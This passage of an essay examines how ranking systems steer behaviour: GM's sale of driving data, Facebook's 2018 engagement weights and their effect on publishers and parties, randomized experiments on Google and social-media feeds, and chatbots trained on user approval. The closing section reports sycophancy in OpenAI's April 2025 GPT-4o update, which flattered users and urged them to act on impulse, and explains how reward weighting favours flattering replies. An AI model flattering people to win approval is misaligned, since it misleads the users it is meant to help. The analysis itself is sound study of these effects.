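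The class action may lead a court to examine the quality of the data. The plaintiffs allege that the information GM shared was "inaccurate, flawed, and materially misleading", and Judge Thrash let them pursue claims against both brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Even an accurate record that a car braked hard at 5:40 p.m. can be poor evidence of careless driving.

California already had a different kind of rule, which bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians, but the state's investigation found that insurers had ordered no reports on them, probably because of this rule. Californians lost privacy, but the sales didn't raise their premiums. The rule protected drivers whether or not they had read a consent form or heard of Smart Driver. However, it also keeps out the voluntary monitoring programs that reduce accidents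 elsewhere.

### Secret and open scoring

Drivers who know that an insurer is scoring them tend to drive more safely, at least while the scoring lasts. Smart Driver customers who used the app could see feedback and may have improved, but they didn't know that their insurer might see the record too, so their premium gave them no additional reason to slow down. Customers who didn't know they were enrolled had no reason to drive differently, even though the ratings could raise their premiums.

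An insurer interested only in prediction might prefer a secret score, because people who know they are being scored drive better than they normally do and can game the score.

Keeping driving scores secret removes their main public benefit, which is fewer crashes. The scores then only move money from drivers with bad ratings to insurers or to drivers with good ones. Drivers also can't correct a mistake in a record they've never heard of, or look for an insurer that doesn't use it.

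GM's case falls outside behavioral governance because the working test requires steering, and there is no evidence that the hidden ratings changed how anyone drove. The case does have most of the test's features. The ratings had real consequences, and GM sold data on millions of people. Drivers could hardly leave a program they didn't know they were in, and they couldn't question the standard or remove whoever set it. A regulator who looked only for changes in behavior would have missed the harm.

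Publicity could change that, because a driver who has read about GM and isn't sure what their own car reports might brake more gently or disconnect the car from the internet. Like Hamilton's man with the private browser window, they would be responding to what a company could do, whether or not it was doing it.

Social media companies can use a formula to influence users who don't know about it, because the formula decides which posts they see.

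## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed target

Facebook and most other social networks use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to click on them, react to them, comment on them or keep watching. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the method in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The software first narrows the available posts to a few hundred. A machine-learning model then estimates the chance that the user will like, comment on or share each one, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. The system multiplies each chance by a weight that engineers choose, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

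Suppose a like is worth 1 point and the system must choose between a friend's vacation photo and an article about plans to close a local school.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| School article | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Raising the value of a comment from 5 points to 15 puts the article first, although the posts and the user's tastes haven't changed. The article moves ahead once a comment is worth more than about 8 points.

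### A new goal for the feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed the target of its news feed for users around the world. Adam Mosseri, then head of the news feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook already considered how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and favor posts from friends and family over those from Pages, the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures. Mosseri warned that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach.

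Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He said research had found passive viewing, especially of video, to be worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

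Facebook also had a less publicized reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from more than 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Gizmodo later published many of them, and its index, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, lists one called "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change".

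The team had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction was worth. According to Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post after getting each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

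In the first half of 2018, Facebook's news feed ranking gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment needed only about five different words to be significant. Tone didn't matter, so an insult could earn as many points as a condolence.

Facebook reduced the points when the people interacting weren't close, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Even so, a stranger's significant comment was worth 9 points, compared with 1 for an undiscounted like. The weights on comments and reshares fit poorly with the survey, which had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than how, and that many put little value on having their posts reshared.

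Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a way to measure the change's success. In Narayanan's reconstruction, the ranking formula also used similar weights. The change worked by the company's measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

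In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people are "guilty of saying", got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Articles about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

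BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't prove that negative comments cause clicks, since a provocative headline can attract both. The researcher predicted in a memo that some publishers would resist the incentive and others would profit from it at their audience's expense.

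Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019 Facebook researchers wrote up what parties had told them on a trip to Europe. The social media team of one Polish party, which the researchers didn't name, estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they "try not to" make such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

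### How far to trust these accounts

The parties were describing their own motives, and a party that has run a nasty campaign has reason to blame an algorithm. Facebook also changed the ranking for everyone, so nobody could compare the Polish parties with similar parties still on the old formula. But the parties were admitting something unflattering, and parties with little else in common gave much the same account.

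A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the Polish account with public data. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that after 2018 the most widely shared party posts were more likely to be negative, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the claim about incentives, but there was less support for the claim about how parties responded. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appears to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. But Batorski looked only at official pages, and the parties did much of their fighting elsewhere.

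The ranking could also change politics without changing how any party posted, by giving more reach to parties that already wrote angry posts. The far-right Confederation, founded in late 2018, never had to adapt to the new formula. It had 664,000 Facebook followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. The head of its social media team called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm" and said it suited the party's emotional messages. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem, said that posts without "blood" rarely reached people who didn't already agree with the party.

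Evidence from the United States is just as hard to interpret. Researchers found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, though the Democrats posted more. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not tell what caused the shift without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

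Batorski also co-wrote *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), a study of about 6 million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries, including Poland and Spain. Negative posts were less common than others and got less engagement, which counts against the idea that negative posts always do better on Facebook. The study doesn't refute the complaints of 2018 and 2019, because the posts date from 2020 to 2024, after Facebook had begun to change the weights, and they come from newsrooms rather than political parties.

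The internal documents are good evidence that the formula rewarded provocative posts and that some publishers and parties felt they had to respond, but weak evidence of how much the total supply of posts changed. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output.

### What Facebook changed and what it left alone

Staff proposed several remedies. In 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others wanted to lower the value of the emoji reactions that were most common on toxic posts and misinformation. At the last minute, Facebook abandoned a plan to lower their value worldwide, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

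In the spring of 2020 Facebook adopted a stronger measure for posts about civic issues and health. It stopped giving them extra points when the system expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on them or share them again. Early tests had shown that reducing this bonus also reduced the spread of false content. Staff proposed removing it for all posts, partly because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, presented a broader change to Zuckerberg in April 2020, he was open to testing it. But she reported that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the proxy that the change was meant to correct, so Facebook was judging the correction by how much it would lower that proxy.

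Facebook did change many of the weights that year.

| Interaction | First half of 2018 | During 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" or "sad" reaction | 5 | 1.5, then 2 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 1.5, then 0 |
| Reshare | 5 without text, 30 with significant text | 1.5 |
| Significant comment | 30 | Still far more than a like |

Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been using to push posts up the feed. Until then, a comment of one period had counted as much as 15 likes.

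After Facebook cut the angry reaction's value to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site didn't drop. But the angry reaction had always been a small part of the total. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points to the likes' 63 billion. Comments and reshares probably did more to shape what publishers wrote, and Narayanan suspects that keeping the value of comments high while cutting that of reshares made divisive posts do even better.

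In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote posts that users had described as "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one. That August Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

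### The company's reply

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that if Facebook were the main cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular, which it isn't. In a memo to staff, Facebook defended the change as based on research on well-being, but acknowledged that showing people more posts from friends and family also meant showing them more from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

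Zuckerberg called the claim that Facebook promoted anger for profit "deeply illogical", arguing that advertisers don't want to appear beside angry posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's headline about anger on the grounds that Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight.

These replies convincingly answer the claims that Facebook set out to make people angry or that it divided whole countries. But Facebook's own staff had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded publishers and political parties for provocative posts. Backstrom came close to conceding this when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization.

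### Aimed at readers, felt by writers

Facebook's 2018 target was meant to get users to talk to one another more and watch less. Users who ignored the change lost nothing, but a publisher whose posts drew no comments could lose its audience. The feed's formula therefore gave an incentive mainly to the people who write for Facebook's users, and it influenced users through what they then saw.

The 2018 update could change a reader's feed by selecting differently from the same posts or by leading writers to produce different ones. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares the share of political posts in people's feeds with a statistical forecast of what it would have been without the update. It finds an immediate, very large and lasting effect. The study suggests that political content survived a change that pushed down Pages in general because it naturally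 starts the kind of discussion the formula rewarded. A forecast is less reliable than a control group, and this one can't separate the effect of the new formula from the effect of writers adapting to it.

Facebook would have had trouble predicting how publishers and political parties would respond to the new formula. It tested the formula three times on some of its users before the launch. But those users saw posts by the same publishers and parties as everyone else, and the publishers and parties had no reason to change what they posted until the formula applied to most of their audience. Randomized tests of feeds by outside researchers have the same problem.

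For publishers and parties, the ranking met most of the criteria in the working test for governance. It determined how many people they reached, applied to all of them, and used weights set by people they couldn't vote out. They could leave Facebook, but they would lose the audience it brought them. The news site Topix, which got most of its visitors from Facebook, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

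Facebook intended part of this steering. It often set high weights on features it wanted people to adopt, and a live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts. Mosseri had told Pages in his announcement that live videos got six times as many interactions as regular videos. Nobody appears to have chosen to reward outrage in the same way. But Facebook's researchers had documented the effect by 2019, and from then on the company knowingly kept the parts of the formula that it didn't change.

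The announcement also said that Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. This is one of Slee's guardrails. Because the company had made comments valuable, it had to decide which ways of getting them were legitimate.

### Hildebrandt on proxies

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt offers a more general explanation in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022). A recommender system is supposed to give people what they like, need or want, which are three different things. Engineers have to use proxies for all of them, such as clicks or purchases, and Hildebrandt argues that no proxy will ever be identical to what it stands for. Engineers can find better proxies, but only if they consider who profits from the choice of proxy.

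Hildebrandt argues that companies funded by advertising have a perverse incentive. Their systems are supposed to discover, or "mine", people's preferences, but the companies earn more if the systems also partly "make" those preferences by shifting them towards whatever is profitable. Like Slee, Hildebrandt expects a measure to get worse once people respond to its use, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. The number of long comments may have been a reasonable sign of conversation between friends before 2018, but it became a worse one once publishers had a reason to start arguments.

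Hildebrandt thinks people can adapt to a measure without gaming it. Her example is academics whose careers depend on their publication counts. They become part of a feedback loop and gradually change their idea of good work. The Spanish parties seem to have been at an earlier stage, since they still disliked the posts they felt obliged to write.

The argument is conceptual, and Hildebrandt says that asking for data to prove it misunderstands the point. She also doubts that targeting people by their behavior works as well as companies tell advertisers. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems remake what people want, and the Facebook documents don't resolve this tension. They show writers adapting to a proxy, which can change what readers see even if readers' preferences stay the same.

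### How Meta describes its ranking now

Facebook's parent company, Meta, still uses the language of 2018. In a description of the feed online in March 2026, Meta said it uses explicit signals, such as likes, comments and reshares, and implicit ones, such as viewing a post, to "predict what's meaningful to you". Users can adjust the result by choosing favorites and snoozing or unfollowing accounts. A more recent idea is to connect people through shared interests, for example by pointing someone who bakes sourdough to friends who can give advice. Social Media Today, a trade publication, saw this as another attempt to get people talking in the app.

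Publishers have since had to adjust again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that later updates made news harder to see, so a newsroom that had learned to write to attract comments could still lose readers.

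## Experiments that measure how much ranking changes what people do

Facebook's 2018 change left no comparison group. Experiments create one by randomly assigning people to see different rankings over the same period. Researchers have run such experiments on search engines and several social networks.

### Moving Google's top result

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes an experiment in which 85 participants installed a browser extension called Powermeter, which ran from September 2023 to January 2024. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. It then, at random, left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or made both changes. It recorded the position of each click but not the search query.

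The participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

In Google's own order, the top result got 43% of the clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%. The paper's introduction reports this as a 42% loss, although the rounded shares imply 44%. When the result was moved down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of well over half its clicks.

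Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, even if Google had ranked it third. A search company that judged its ranking only by clicks could therefore think any of these orders was right, much like the lender whose forecast of defaults came true because of its own prices. But Google's order wasn't arbitrary, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in that position than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

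The loss rose to 66% when the page also had advertisements and shopping boxes, but this figure is based on less data. It comes only from searches where Google displayed a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total and produced fewer than 2,000 clicks across seven page arrangements. Because the extension could hide advertisements and boxes but not add them, the researchers compared pages without them to pages that had them and on which the extension had moved the top result down one place. With shopping boxes alone, the loss was 53%.

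### A lower bound on Google's power

Performative power is the largest change a firm could cause in people's behavior, so each swap gives only a lower bound on it. Powermeter made mild changes, whereas Google could move a website to the tenth page. Moving the top result down two places shows that Google can change whether people click on that result in at least 27 of every 100 searches.

The true number for that swap could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the swap led a few people to click on a result they would otherwise have skipped, those clicks would offset some of the lost clicks, even though both are changes in behavior.

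Larger changes are hard to test because users notice when results get worse. An experiment on Bing that featured in the European Commission's case against Google ended after a week for that reason.

That case, known as Google Shopping, was partly about how much traffic a search engine can redirect. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. Google argued on appeal that the Commission's data analysis contained errors, but the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

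Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an investigator could use their results in such a case:

traffic Google can redirect = share of visitors who come from Google × share of those who come while the site is in the top two results × loss of clicks

Suppose 80% of a comparison site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two. The researchers reduce the 66% loss by a fifth, because the effect may be smaller for a site in second place. The site would then lose 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of its traffic. The 80% is realistic, since the Commission reported figures of up to 82%, but the 70% and the reduction of a fifth are assumptions.

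A sample of 85 people is enough to show that position affects clicks, because the extension randomized every search and so produced thousands of comparisons. But it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect among all Google users, because the researchers recruited people they trusted, personally or by email, and a few heavy searchers may have supplied much of the data. The Commission found a similar loss in Britain when a result dropped two places, which gives some support to the estimate. The Bing results are much less certain because they come from only about 600 searches.

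A website that drops one place in Google's results can lose over 40% of its clicks from Google, while a person who clicks on a slightly worse link loses little. Here too, ranking puts more pressure on publishers than on readers.

### What people click and what they say they want

A company that ranks posts by engagement treats a click or a reply as a sign that the user wanted to see the post. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior "revealed" and one that people report when asked "stated."

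In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement ranking with chronological order on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

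In the study, tweets from the engagement ranking were 0.24 standard deviations higher in hostility to the other political side and 0.47 higher in anger. Users also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations moves an answer from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile.

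Overall, people wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Time spent therefore seems to be a particularly poor proxy for which political tweets people want to see.

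Ranking by stated preferences has its own drawback, which is that it can hide posts from the other political side. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favor of the less hostile tweet largely solved this problem. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, far fewer than a platform has.

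This study shows what an engagement ranking selects, but it can't show how a feed changes people over time because every participant rated tweets from both feeds in one sitting.

### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which researchers replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with chronological ones for up to three months. These users became much less active and spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes, including polarization.

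The ranking may still have influenced these people's politics. Most of them had presumably used ranked feeds for years, and any earlier influence might not disappear within three months.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one and of switching the other way. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between the two feeds, the researchers paid American users to stay on one of them, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

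| | Switched from chronological to ranked | Switched from ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Views on policy and current news | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No significant change | No significant change |

For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

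Turning the ranking on and turning it off probably had different effects because the ranking changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and some users who switched to it began following conservative activists. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows those accounts, so much of its influence remains.

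Another possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out, is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else, for instance by wanting more control over what they see. The result also depends on what X's ranking favored in 2023. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended the conservative tilt, and an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

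The experiment also reveals a weakness in how companies often measure a ranking's influence, which is to keep a holdout group off a new system and compare it with everyone else. If they create the group later, by removing people who have used the system for years, they may find no effect because the system has already changed those people's behavior.

### Changing what a feed favors

Another of the 2020 experiments kept a ranked feed but changed what it favored. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For about half of them, Facebook moved down posts from friends, groups and Pages that shared their politics. The share of such posts in what they saw dropped from 54% to 36%.

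None of the eight political attitudes in the study changed measurably. One was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Time on Facebook didn't change significantly either. People with the altered feed reacted at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they did see, which partly offset the change to their feed.

But most posts from like-minded friends are not about politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, and the altered feed reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the total.

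*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X that 1,256 people completed in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence or contempt for the other party, and labeled a post hostile if it had at least four. A browser extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days, then moved hostile posts down the feeds of some participants and inserted extra ones into the feeds of others.

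People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

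The 2024 preprint found no significant change in how much people used X. According to ScienceBlog, the final version, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports that people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to what they saw at a slightly higher rate.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and broader test. Their extension changed the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 participants got either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

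- more posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- the same, but with fewer insulting or outraged posts
- extra news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum
- political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- political posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties

Across all five, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone about one percentile from the middle of a bell curve. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

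This was one of ten outcomes that the researchers had planned to test, and an effect this small could be a fluke. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the earlier experiment had also found that less hostile feeds made people warmer towards the other party. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

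People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two changes that significantly reduced polarization. A company that ranked by user satisfaction might therefore reject a feed that made users less hostile to their opponents, just as a company that ranked by engagement might.

The effects on time were small and mixed. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The X result conflicts with the published version of the shorter experiment. The type of change may matter, since one of the five alternatives reduced time on X while the others appeared to increase it. Still, less hostile feeds don't always greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform.

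### Why clicks move more than opinions

Standard deviations allow a rough comparison of the search and feed results. People click Google's top result 43% of the time, so the standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is about 50 percentage points. Moving the result down one place reduced the click rate by 19 points, or 0.38 standard deviations. That is about three times the effect of X's ranking on people's political views and 14 times the effect of the five alternative feeds on polarization.

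Ranking affects clicks directly, because people tend to choose from what they see first, and choosing one search result over another usually takes no extra effort. Opinions about a political party, by contrast, develop over years and also depend on family, friends and television. As Nyhan and colleagues point out, even a large change in what people see on Facebook may affect only a small part of all the information they receive. Opinions on recent events may be easier to influence. X's ranking shifted views on the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, but not which party people supported.

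Which posts a ranking change affects probably matters too. The Facebook experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, so its null result probably isn't due to a small sample. Showing people fewer posts from like-minded friends may affect polarization less than showing them fewer attacks on their political opponents.

The weak effects on attitudes also don't settle whether ranking steers what people do. A feed can change whom people follow, what they read and how long they stay without making them dislike the other party more. These experiments give good evidence that ranking changes this behavior, and much weaker evidence that engagement ranking is a major cause of political hostility.

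### When everyone's feed changes at once

In 2020, about 12,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States, or roughly 1 in 20,000, got the feed with fewer like-minded posts. Politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for so few people, as was also the case in Facebook's own tests before the 2018 change.

Suppose 30% of the political posts in people's feeds are hostile, and a trial of a new ranking cuts this to 15%. The trial doesn't show what will happen to that share if the company launches the ranking for everyone. Writers who lose readers might post fewer attacks, lowering the share to 10%, or they might learn to phrase their attacks so that the software misses them, raising it to 25%.

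Readers also affect one another. Someone who sees fewer hostile posts has fewer to pass on, and in a popularity-based ranking, each click affects what later visitors see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalization combined with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more ideologically extreme content.

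These interactions also weaken the lower-bound argument when it is applied to feeds. The argument assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what people click in another, which is reasonable for a few months of searches by 85 people. In a feed, launching a change to everyone could have a smaller effect than the trial did, so the trial's result isn't necessarily a lower bound.

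None of this proves that large collective effects exist. Anyone can explain away a null result by saying that the effect appears only when everybody's feed changes, so that claim needs its own evidence. Stray and colleagues expect their alternatives to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them, partly because writers would have a reason to be more constructive. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. The European parties' complaints to Facebook are some evidence that writers respond to ranking, but they don't show how much.

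A platform could test how ranking changes what publishers post by launching a new ranking in some countries several months before others. It could also reward randomly chosen groups of publishers for different things and compare what they post. Either test would have to run long enough for publishers to notice and adjust. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adapt to a new ranking, so their six-month experiment probably captured how readers adjusted, but not the effects of many years on a platform.

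### Who can run the tests

Platforms can experiment far more than anyone else, but outsiders rarely learn what they find. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies typically don't disclose their tests and that partnerships with academics are rare and selective.

| Who runs the test | What they can change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Any part of the system, for any number of users | It chooses the questions and whether to publish the answers |
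| Academics with the platform's consent | The platform's actual ranking | The platform decides whether to take part and with whom |
| Outsiders using the platform's own settings | Only the choices the platform offers | They often have to trust participants to stick to the setting |
| Outsiders with a browser extension | What volunteers see on their computers | They can't reach mobile apps, where most social media use takes place |
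| Outsiders on an open network | Feeds, apps and moderation tools | They still control only part of the system |

The 2020 partnership had safeguards. Meta couldn't block publication, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and they took no payment from the company. They also got records of what people saw and did on Facebook. But Meta could have declined to take part, and an agreement about one election doesn't give other researchers the right to repeat the work.

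Experiments run independently of the platform don't need its permission, but they are less precise. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had used the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers also point out that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone.

Extensions let outsiders try rankings that no platform offers. Northeastern Global News reports that other researchers can use the code from the hostile-posts experiment for free. But an extension works mainly with posts the platform has already chosen to send. To increase hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. Extensions also attract people willing to let researchers alter what they see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that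 the volunteers received $20 and knew that their feeds would change, but not in which direction.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue for using networks such as Bluesky, whose design lets outsiders build their own feeds, apps and moderation tools. On these networks, researchers can change the feed itself instead of rearranging it on someone's screen. This would make it easier to study how people respond to different objectives, but it wouldn't show how Facebook's or X's ranking affects the people who use them.

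## Chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which arranges what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own replies, and the company behind it can train it to write the kind that users like. Users' ratings are useful, since a bad one usually means something went wrong. But people also like to hear they are right, so a chatbot can raise its ratings by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy."

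### How a rating changes the next reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, and the company rates them using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each signal has a weight, as likes and comments do in engagement ranking.

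Suppose someone asks whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner. A candid reply mentions how the hosts may have felt, and a flattering one praises the person for standing up for themselves.

| Reply | Score on the other signals | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

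The flattering reply gets the higher score once user approval counts for more than about 29% of the total. A thumbs-up is a proxy for having helped someone, but people usually click it long before they find out whether the advice was good.

Return visits can influence a model even if nobody trains it on them. OpenAI tests new versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between replies, and how they use the product. A company that always releases the version people come back to most will end up with a chatbot that is good at bringing people back, whatever their reasons for returning.

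### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of what happened, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

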